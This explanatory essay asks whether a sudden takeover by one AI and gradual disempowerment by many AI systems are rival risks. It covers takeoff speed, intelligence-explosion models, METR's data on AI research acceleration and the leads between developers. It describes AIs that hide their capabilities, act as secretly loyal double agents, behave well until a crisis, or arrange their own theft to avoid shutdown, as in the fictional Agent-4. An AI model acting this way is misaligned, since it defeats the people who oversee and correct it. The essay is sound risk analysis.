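# Sudden takeover by one AI versus gradual loss of control to many: are the two risks rivals?

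## What are the two scenarios, and how do they differ?

People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) mostly describe two ways humanity could lose control of its future to it. In a sudden unipolar takeover, one AI system, or many copies acting as one, seizes decisive control of the world within days to months. "Unipolar" means that a single party holds the power. In a multipolar world, several AI systems, or the groups that run them, have comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them. This can happen without a coordinated seizure of power.

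Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a story about a single system in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The system in the story is a model called Sable, which reasons in raw numbers instead of words. Its makers set it a large suite of mathematics problems. Sable slips out of their control, and the story runs on through a global pandemic to human extinction. (The pandemic comes in several waves, a detail that AI in Context, in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions among the things its video version left out.)

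The gradual scenario involves many companies and their software rather than a single AI like Sable. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes several versions of one such scenario, the "Production Web". Competing software firms sell a program that studies a company's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Companies that decline to use it fall behind. Within a few years, the most automated firms in materials, construction and utilities have retired their human staff on generous terms and trade largely with one another. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, nobody can stop the facilities, because they are too well defended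 and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen become depleted.

Whether a person can consistently think both scenarios likely depends on exactly how they differ, and their usual names are a poor guide to that. They look like rivals because one AI holds power in the first and many do in the second. If they do exclude each other, being more confident in one means being less confident in the other.

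### Where the two accounts come from

The single-system account is the older one. Yudkowsky was writing about it in the 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Much of the vocabulary comes from that book. "Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. People who expect a short takeoff usually do so because of a feedback loop called the intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

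Bostrom then asked whether a single project might come out of the takeoff able to "dictate the future". Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, another part of the reading guide, splits this into two steps. A project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. It might then use that advantage to form a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest global level. The first step may not lead to the second, since a group of people with such a lead might hesitate to use it. The lead needed also has no fixed size. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today.

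An early objection came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who argued in a guest note in Grace's guide that new technologies normally spread through society before any small group can rule with them. Five years later, Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) offered a two-part alternative to what he called the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe. In the "whimper", institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue what people can measure, such as reported crime or paper profits, and human intentions gradually stop affecting what happens. In the "bang", some of the AI systems in use across society have come to seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while it benefits them, and stop when a crisis leaves people unable to recover.

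Critch's stories followed in 2021. He credited the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 had described an "ascended economy" of companies that run without humans. The name that stuck came from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even through incremental progress, with no sudden jump in what AI can do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes two of the gradual accounts and calls them a new class of scenario, in contrast to the rapid takeovers described by Yudkowsky and Bostrom. "New" seems too strong, since Christiano had laid out the idea in 2019, though most of the papers with "gradual" in their argument do date from 2025.

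Alignment usually means that an AI system reliably pursues what its operators, or people in general, intend. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to economies, states and cultures, and count each as aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. They use this broader definition because an economy can drift away from human interests even if every AI in it obeys its owner. In the Sable scenario, by contrast, the takeover would not have happened if Sable's makers had managed to align it.

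### Speed, number and intent

The names "sudden" and "gradual" refer to speed, but the standard versions of the two scenarios also differ in how many independent powers there are and in whether anyone seizes power deliberately. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats "sudden loss of control" and "gradual loss of control" as separate risks and compares them and four others on seven dimensions. These include intent and polarity (whether the harm comes from one agent or from the interaction of several), but not duration.

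How fast AI improves (the takeoff) is separate from how fast people lose control. In Christiano's "bang" scenario, AI improves and spreads over years, and then a war or a serious cyberattack sets off a cascade of automation failures that nobody can reverse. Conceivably, a system could also become superhuman within a week and then wait. Below, "fast" and "slow" refer to the takeoff. The dividing line is around a year, within Bostrom's "moderate" range.

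People who worry about AI systems fighting one another care most about how many AIs there are, and a fast takeoff does not settle that. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a scenario in which three American companies are within about a month of each other, with a Chinese rival further back. The takeoff takes only months, yet several AIs end up bargaining with and scheming against each other. One of them, Agent-4, has goals that conflict with those of its makers and arranges its own theft to avoid a shutdown. Conversely, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a slow takeoff could still leave one winner.

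As for intent, Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the word "takeover" for cases in which AI systems actively seize power. He distinguishes these from a world that widespread AI has made too complex for people to understand or shape, and from one in which a group of humans uses AI to seize power from everyone else. Critch's "Flash War" shows how a catastrophe could happen without any AI seeking power. Two countries each build an AI system that watches the other's weapons and retaliates automatically against an apparent attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

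The table sorts the named stories by all three variables.

| Takeoff and number of powers | AI seizes power deliberately | No seizure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, one | The fast takeoff in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | – |
| Fast, several | The AI Futures Project's rival AIs | Critch's Flash War |
| Slow, one | Kokotajlo's soft takeoff | – |
| Slow, several | Christiano's "bang" | Christiano's "whimper"; Critch's Production Web; gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) |

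The two classic scenarios are in the top-left and bottom-right corners, so they look like opposites, but choosing between them leaves out the other two corners. Doubting that a single system will win gives no reason to expect a slow or peaceful process, and a slow takeoff could still end violently.

The speed of takeoff and the number of powers that emerge are not independent, though. Christiano grants that a fast enough takeoff would bring his expectations closer to the picture of sudden takeover he set out to replace, because his stories depend on AI being in wide use and a fast takeoff leaves little time for that. Critch, by contrast, expects competitive pressure to have much the same effect at either speed, and he retells his Production Web story as a "flash economy" that forms within about a year. Both can be right, because speed may affect how many powers are likely to emerge without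 determining the number.

Intent is the roughest way to sort the two scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues say their scenario doesn't need *coordinated* power-seeking, but it can still include plenty of the ordinary kind, such as a company lobbying to protect its automated business. Christiano concedes that there is no clean line between a system that pursues a bad stand-in for what people want and one that has stopped pursuing it.

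The scenarios do not differ in how badly they can end either, since both can lead to an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other event that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential for a good future. The Production Web ends in extinction, as Sable's story does. But the gradual account also covers milder endings, which can be described using three categories from Bales. People suffer "incapacitation" when they lose the ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and build a decent life. They suffer "disenfranchisement" when humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation, and "domination" when AI systems have illegitimate power over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version they call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In Bales's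 terms, this is disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Kulveit and colleagues still count it as an enormous loss of human potential. A reader who disagrees will find gradual disempowerment much less alarming, and may also think it more likely, because a much milder world would count as an example of it.

### How to count AI systems

The number of powers sounds like the simplest of the three variables. It isn't, because AI systems can be copied.

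*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, has a fictional company, OpenBrain, running 250,000 copies of a model called Agent-3. The copies work as something like a giant corporation, with managers and subdivisions, which makes them look like one agent. But the safety team also uses the copies against each other. It gives one copy a problem, wipes the memory, poses the problem again in a different framing and treats any mismatch between the answers as suspect. In this test, the copies act as separate witnesses. The model's internals are identical in both arrangements, but the arrangements differ in whether the copies share memories, can communicate and work towards a common end.

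In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, people try to turn one AI agent into many by separating its copies. When OpenBrain grows suspicious of Agent-4, it locks the memory bank that the copies share so that they cannot coordinate in secret. Government testers also cut their own copies off from the rest.

Ownership can have the same effect. Grace notes that the copies of one AI program might together outclass the rest of humanity without conferring a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties across society control them and they do not form a single strategic unit. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. Whether the copies stay divided depends on whether they keep serving their separate users, so their alignment matters as well as their number.

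Separate AI systems can also merge into one. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 and the Chinese model Deep-1 start with different goals. Each has reason to fear betrayal, so they combine hundreds of thousands of copies of both into a joint entity that neither can easily defect from.

A binding agreement can go nearly as far. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined the term broadly from the start. A singleton must be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could all do this. So could a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself, or a world whose members had all come to share the same basic values. (That last case would fit one of the empty cells of the table, as a single power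 that arrives slowly, with no seizure.) The members may still pursue very different aims, as citizens of a liberal state do. The EA Forum's entry on the singleton describes the requirement loosely as humanity as a whole behaving roughly like a coherent agent.

Enforcement separates a singleton from a truce, as two of the fictional stories show. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a superintelligence called Consensus-1 that enforces a treaty limiting Agent-4 to at most a quarter of the resources in space and Deep-2, the successor to Deep-1, to at most half. If Consensus-1 can hold both to those terms, that world has one power at the top, however many AIs live in it. In Critch's flash economy, three automated organisations also divide up the Earth and the space above it to avoid a conflict, but each then fortifies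 its own sector in case the others attack. No higher power enforces their agreement, so they remain three separate powers at peace.

The right number of AIs to count can also depend on the question. Bales remarks that it is unclear what counts as one AI system, and adds that for his purposes it does not matter whether there are many systems or many running threads of a few systems. That seems right for his question, which is whether humans lose power. If a hundred AIs with different goals cooperate reliably against people, people in effect face a single opponent. But the difference between one AI and a hundred is crucial to whether those AIs might later go to war over what they have won.

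## Could one AI system pull far enough ahead to take control?

A single AI that takes over the world would have to beat other AIs as well as people, so it would need a large lead over its rivals. The usual story of how it gets one begins when AI systems take over the work of AI research. Progress accelerates. The company that was slightly ahead gets the acceleration first, which widens its lead, until its AI has a decisive strategic advantage. (Most versions of this story, unlike Kokotajlo's from 2019, involve a fast takeoff.)

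In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether AI takeoff would be "local", with one project outgrowing everyone else. Yudkowsky held that an AI able to improve its own design would then be better at improving it again, so one project might go from unimpressive to unstoppable before anyone caught up. He pointed to the fairly small change from ape brains to human ones, which gave humans a power over the planet that chimpanzees don't share. Hanson answered that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements from across the economy, which firms sell to each other or copy, so AI might make the whole world economy grow much faster without any one team outgrowing everybody else combined. Neither had any data on automated AI research, but some exists now.

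### Does AI research speed itself up?

Many models of an intelligence explosion depend on a parameter called r, the number of times software capability doubles each time research effort doubles. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains that r is 1 if doubling the effort makes an algorithm twice as efficient in its use of computing power, and 2 if it makes the algorithm four times as efficient.

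The threshold for r is 1 because that is where the research workforce grows as fast as the work required. Suppose AI does all the research and the company gets no new chips. Software that is twice as good lets the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers. Doubling the total research done so far means doing as much again as the company has ever done, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. With each doubling, the software improves by a factor of 2^r, and the workforce grows with it. If r is exactly 1, the workforce keeps pace with the work and progress is exponential. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer.

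In symbols, capability A equals E^r, where E is total effort, and E grows at a rate proportional to A. Each doubling of A takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before, which is about 71% as long at r = 2 and twice as long at r = 0.5. If the first doubling took three months at r = 2, infinitely many doublings would take about ten months in total. In reality, r would eventually fall as software neared its physical limits.

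The research group Forethought has done much of the work on this question. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from past data that the feedback from automating AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there, returned to the subject in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026). In his chart illustrating the models, the curves with r above 1 shoot upwards five to eight months after AI takes over the research, while those with r below 1 fizzle.

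People usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Davidson's post examines a flaw in this method, which is that some algorithms help much only in large training runs. In his invented example, a technique might save about 10% at 10^20 operations but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. Companies have been scaling up their training runs, so some of the efficiency gains they measure come from the extra computing power. During a software explosion, computing power would stay nearly fixed and most of that extra gain would disappear, so r would be lower than these estimates suggest.

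Davidson thinks the correction is small. In another made-up example, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. The fairer test runs the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10^25. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the gain is 2.5 times. The bias depends on how much compute grew between measurements, and Davidson guesses that companies measure every few months. Only the companies can check this, and he asks them to publish the data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is harsher, arguing that the empirical work so far has used flawed data and models.

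Better evidence came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the result: Anthropic's AI capabilities advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

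Doubling the pace of progress would take far more than double the research labour, according to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and had no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, the algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the acceleration, which is four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

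The tenfold figure also supports the case for compute bottlenecks, since on Cotra's assumptions ten times the labour produced only about twice the progress. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and a million AI researchers with the same chips will spend much of their time waiting. In the strongest version of this view, the scarcer input limits progress and extra labour adds almost nothing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers that version refuted, because labour surged, growth in compute did not accelerate, and progress sped up anyway. He still thinks compute could become the limit somewhat later, which he always found more plausible than the strongest version.

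Davidson has become much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow, which he says could "still go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster. Lifland and colleagues are more confident. They think AI that can replace the best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

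Davidson's caution seems right for now, because the data cover one company over one year and outsiders cannot check the most important part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

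### What is a three-month lead worth?

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

Suppose two companies both improve at that rate and one is three months ahead. The leader's time horizon is then 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, times as long as the follower's, and the ratio stays at 1.8 while both keep the same pace. Now suppose that only the leader automates its research, and its doubling time falls to 0.9 months. Over the next 3.6 months, the leader's horizon doubles four times, a factor of 16, while the follower's doubles once. The ratio rises to 1.8 × 16 ÷ 2, or about 14. At its old pace, the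 follower would need nearly fourteen months to reach the leader's new position, up from three.

The result depends heavily on when the follower speeds up too.

| Assumption | Leader's horizon relative to follower's |
|---|---|
| Neither company speeds up | 1.8 |
| Both switch to 0.9-month doublings on the same day | 1.8 |
| Both become two to three times faster, the follower three months later | 3 to 6 |
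| Both switch to 0.9-month doublings, the follower three months later | 10 |
| Only the leader switches, for 3.6 months | 14 and rising |

The middle row uses Davidson's estimate for automation without an explosion. If doubling times have stopped falling, a follower can keep the ratio from growing further by automating its research when it reaches the leader's old level. In an explosion, doubling times would keep falling for a while, and the ratio would keep rising.

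These ratios do not measure power. A horizon measures how long a task a model can finish, mostly in software, and equal multiples do not represent equal gains even in that ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks which take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time is more reliable. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but such an error would probably shift both companies' horizons together, so it matters less for the ratio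 between them.

The tasks also leave out much of what a takeover would require. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which it can't readily do for decisions such as whom to bribe or whether a general is bluffing.

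Whether a given lead is decisive depends on the contest. If the follower's AI can already do everything a country needs for its defence, a horizon 14 times as long may gain the leader very little. But a horizon twice as long might be enough if it let the leader break into computers that nobody else knew how to secure.

### How close are the developers?

The three-month lead in the example is realistic. According to Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years.

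Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of how far everyone else is behind the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. These figures show no obvious sign that the leaders are pulling away.

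Other estimates are similar or somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The earlier analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some models may therefore seem closer than they are because they do unusually well on familiar tests.

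The gap in ability between open and closed AI models can grow even if open models stay the same number of months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months and converts it into a task-length ratio of 1.74, meaning that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. This is consistent with the report's estimate that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean a ratio of about 2.3.

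Followers stay close partly because they learn from the leaders' models. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. How much this matters is unclear. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

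All of these comparisons use public models, and the companies have better ones. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's public releases alone, apart from one jump, can look like steady progress. The acceleration to about 1.9 times the old rate is clear only after METR adds the internal models. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the companies run their AIs with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. Raschka's 93 days could therefore understate the real gap by a good deal. But the gap that matters most to whether there will be a single winner is between one company's best internal model and the next company's, and nobody has published it.

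### From a lead to control

In her June essay, Cotra describes how a company could turn such a gap into power over governments. She starts from the premise that people increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Developers already use it to find and patch software vulnerabilities, because attackers can use it to find them too. Auditors may come to need it to detect automated fraud, and police to counter drones. Armies would depend on it to hold off other armies' AI. These defenses can work as long as the defenders' systems are about as good as the attackers'.

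If AI enormously accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months around the time that research is automated could leave one company with AI vastly more capable than everyone else's. No other system could then defend against it. In Cotra's example, people might have to rely entirely on Claude to protect them from Claude.

From there, Cotra sees two ways the company could gain power. It could supply its AI to the police and the military, which would become wholly dependent on it. If the AI were secretly loyal to the company, the government would in effect be full of double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI off the market and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military. Cotra is mainly concerned about AI that obeys a company or its chief executive, but an AI that obeyed no one could take either route.

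The weapons route depends on better AI quickly producing better technology of other kinds. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. A few months' lead in AI could then, in theory, become many years' lead in military technology. But someone would still have to build and test the weapons without an alarmed government noticing. The route through dependence looks easier to carry out than to resist, because it requires no secret factories and the victims install the systems themselves. It is also slower, since armies take time to buy things, and a government that saw the danger could insist on a second supplier.

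### Leaks, imitation and governments

The best case against a single winner is a modern version of Hanson's. Ideas leak, and rivals can imitate whatever they see working. Even Lifland and colleagues, who expect an explosion soon, think China will probably be able to steal the training recipe for an AI that can replace human researchers, and maybe the model itself. Anthropic evidently takes leaks seriously, because it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The leader also depends on other companies. A handful of factories, mainly in Taiwan, make the industry's most advanced chips, and many data centres belong to outside firms that could cut off the power.

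States can also intervene. In a comment on Cotra's June essay, a reader called Linch predicts that partial or full nationalisation of AI companies is much more likely than a company overpowering its government. The White House, for example, might control the models' goals and when companies release them. This would stop a private firm from ruling, but it could also give a state the lead. State intervention is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that one company could take control than to the idea that one AI could, unless a foreign rival is strong enough to threaten retaliation.

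The reply is that all of these checks take time. An explosion in software alone would need no new factories, since the leader could run it on chips it already had. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) therefore describes it as faster and harder to govern than one that needs new hardware. Stolen models would also go out of date quickly. If the leader's horizon doubled every 0.9 months, a copy stolen two months ago would have a horizon less than a quarter as long as the current model's. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, which a company can prevent by keeping its best model to itself, and governments can respond only to what they know about.

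This reply seems fairly strong against imitation, if the explosion lasts weeks or a few months. It is weaker against theft of the methods. A thief who gets the training recipe early can start the same feedback loop, given comparable chips, which China may not have. As the table shows, a follower that speeds up on the same day as the leader never falls further behind in relative terms. The reply is weakest against states and the owners of data centres, who can stop the leader's AI without matching it, as long as they act while a human can still switch it off. An AI that hides how capable it has become could take away that chance. So an AI could quite plausibly pull far ahead in software without being able to take control against all opposition.

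### What the scenario needs

A sudden takeover by one AI through this route requires roughly the following:

1. AI does nearly all of AI research, including the choice of what to try next. It is close to this in coding, and further away in judgement.
2. r stays above 1 for many doublings with hardly any new chips. METR's findings make this more likely than it looked a year ago, but compute could still become the limit.
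3. Rivals get the same speed-up too late to matter. A delay of three months could be enough if doubling times fall below a month. With today's doubling times it wouldn't be.
4. The lead includes the abilities that win conflicts, and the AI gains enough control over computers, weapons or people before governments and the owners of its hardware can stop it.
5. The AI is misaligned with the people who run it, its copies work together, and its makers fail to notice in time. Otherwise the winner, if there is one, is a company or a state.

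These conditions are not independent. A high r would shorten the time rivals have to catch up and governments have to react, so the third and fourth conditions become much easier to meet once the second holds. Someone who estimated each probability separately and multiplied them would underestimate the chance that all the conditions hold.

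## How could many AI systems erode human control without a takeover?

The argument for gradual disempowerment starts by assuming that AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people in most of what they do, and that the organisations using it compete with one another. These assumptions are more ordinary than the conditions for a sudden takeover, hardly any of which gradual disempowerment needs. No company has to pull far ahead, AI doesn't have to speed up AI research, and every AI can do exactly what its owner asks.

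*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper that named the scenario, describes two ways people keep institutions working in their interest. They do it explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and they do it without trying because institutions need them. A factory needs workers, an army needs soldiers and a government needs taxpayers, so each has to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to take part. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

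An institution that can use AI instead of people has less reason to look after them. As people have less money and less that institutions need, their votes and purchases also have less influence. Where an institution already profits from something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI can pursue that profit more effectively than people did. Anyone who objects can keep humans involved, but will be slower and more expensive than competitors who don't, and will lose to them. If this goes far enough in enough places, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

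Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with almost all of this. He adds a premise the paper leaves unstated, that owners will increasingly set up their AIs to act on their own because an AI that waits for instructions gets less done. He also warns that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover and could take just a few years.

### The economy and culture

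Firms would hand decisions to AI for ordinary reasons, without anyone deciding that people should stop running an industry. Suppose two freight companies use AI to set prices and routes. One requires a manager to approve every large change, which takes a day. The other lets the AI decide within seconds. If the AI's decisions are usually better than the manager's, the approval step costs the first company both salary and lost business, and its owners eventually drop it.

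As more firms do this, wages fall and spending power moves to people who own capital. This hurts most workers, but it is not yet a loss of human control, because the owners are human. Shareholders today often know little about what their companies are doing but still get the profits. They could use AI to invest and to monitor managers.

Defenders of the argument answer that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. A worker who loses her savings can keep working, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If nearly everyone lived on investments or public payments, they would be in the pensioner's position. So the economic argument alone better supports the claim that a few owners would gain power than the claim that everyone would lose it.

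Culture has similarly depended on people. Until recently, people had to make and pass on every song, sermon and slogan, so an idea that ruined its followers had trouble spreading for long. AI can now produce and circulate ideas itself, and also keep people company. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, describes a controlled study by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children living with robots at home formed strong bonds with them within days, though the robots could not speak.

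*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Such teams may win by working faster, even if their work reflects human values less well. Important work would then gradually move away from what people value, even while people were still nominally responsible for it. The study does not count every case of following an AI's advice as a loss of power, which seems right, since people defer to doctors without losing control of their lives.

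How much cultural influence AI would take from people is hard to judge. People with money can pay for the culture they like, and AI may make good propaganda cheap for every side. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire partly because no royalist was as funny. If AI could make any cause's material about equally engaging, a group with 1% of the budget might be able to compete with a group with 99%. But culture also shapes what people want to pay for. People in poor countries already influence political arguments in rich ones by running anonymous social media accounts for fairly small payments.

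### A state that no longer taxes wages

Imagine a government that raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. Over fifteen years, AI takes over most work. The economy grows but wages shrink, and by the end the government raises $200 billion a year, almost all from companies that AI runs with hardly any staff. The figures in the table are invented.

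| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from taxes on wages | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly revenue from taxes on profits | $20 billion | $190 billion |
| Share of revenue lost during a general strike | 100% | 5% |
| Extra yearly revenue from spending $1 billion more a year on schools | $1.2 billion | $0.15 billion |

At first, a general strike stops both wages and company operations, so the government loses all its income until the strike ends. Fifteen years later, the companies can keep running without the strikers, so the government still collects tax from them. The financial case for spending more on schools also weakens. If that spending eventually raises wages by 1.5%, as assumed in the table, it more than pays for itself when wage taxes bring in $80 billion, but falls far short when they bring in $10 billion. A finance minister who wants to increase revenue would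 now do better to build power stations for data centres than to spend more on schools.

Meanwhile, the companies gain leverage over the government. A company that pays a quarter of the profit taxes contributes $47.5 billion, nearly five times as much as all wage earners together, and can threaten to move abroad. If AI also runs the police and the army, the government no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

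Citizens would still have the vote, and the government would be twice as rich as before, so it could easily pay everyone a good income. But it would no longer lose much by refusing. Elections have usually been backed by threats such as strikes, riots or mutiny, and by this point those threats would be much weaker.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a country to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from resources such as oil rather than from its citizens' labour. The paper gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and asserts that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend a good deal on their citizens while giving them little say. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people would lose influence while living comfortably than that they would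 starve in large numbers. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still needs its people to work.

Mowshowitz doubts that taxes matter much, and thinks people's influence comes mainly from the work they do and the trouble they could cause. The example supports this view. If the government had taxed only profits from the start, a general strike would still have cost it all its revenue before AI took over the work, and almost none afterwards. This is a problem for the paper's remedy, a tax on the tokens (small chunks of text) that AI models process. The paper wants governments to pass this tax before they lose the incentive to, but although the tax could pay for people's incomes, it would not make the state need people again.

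Defenders sometimes compare the future voter to the British monarch. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no real say in how the government spends them. Critics reply that kings lost their power partly through force. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and an invasion drove out James II. Later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. On this reading, the comparison suggests a few violent takeovers followed by peaceful surrenders.

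### Why one institution might not rescue another

People normally use one institution to correct another. Voters ask the state to regulate companies that behave badly, and newspapers and protest movements rally voters against the state when it behaves badly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken these defences at the same time. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI would spend some of the profits on lobbying and on persuading the public that replacement is good. The resulting laws would make them richer still. A state could also use AI to influence opinion, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against the state or the companies.

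These feedback loops could also preserve human control. Institutions serve people fairly well today, and the same connections could keep it that way, with rich citizens electing a responsive government that protects their wealth. Because a feedback loop can amplify change in either direction, the argument depends mostly on the initial economic pressure to replace people being stronger than any pressure against it.

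The economist Tyler Cowen writes in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) that he is "very far from convinced". He asks when humans were ever in control, and expects ownership of AI to be widely spread. A lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely unite against individuals who aren't criminals. Cowen thinks American and Chinese AIs are similarly unlikely to collude against people, and that "checks and balances forever" is the more likely result.

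Mowshowitz replies that the scenario doesn't require collusion among AIs. To prevent it, people would have to agree not to hand over control, and competition makes that hard. Checks and balances among AIs might not help people, just as those among humans have done little for monkeys. This answers the point about collusion, but not the one about ownership. If many people own AIs and their property rights hold, they are much better placed than monkeys.

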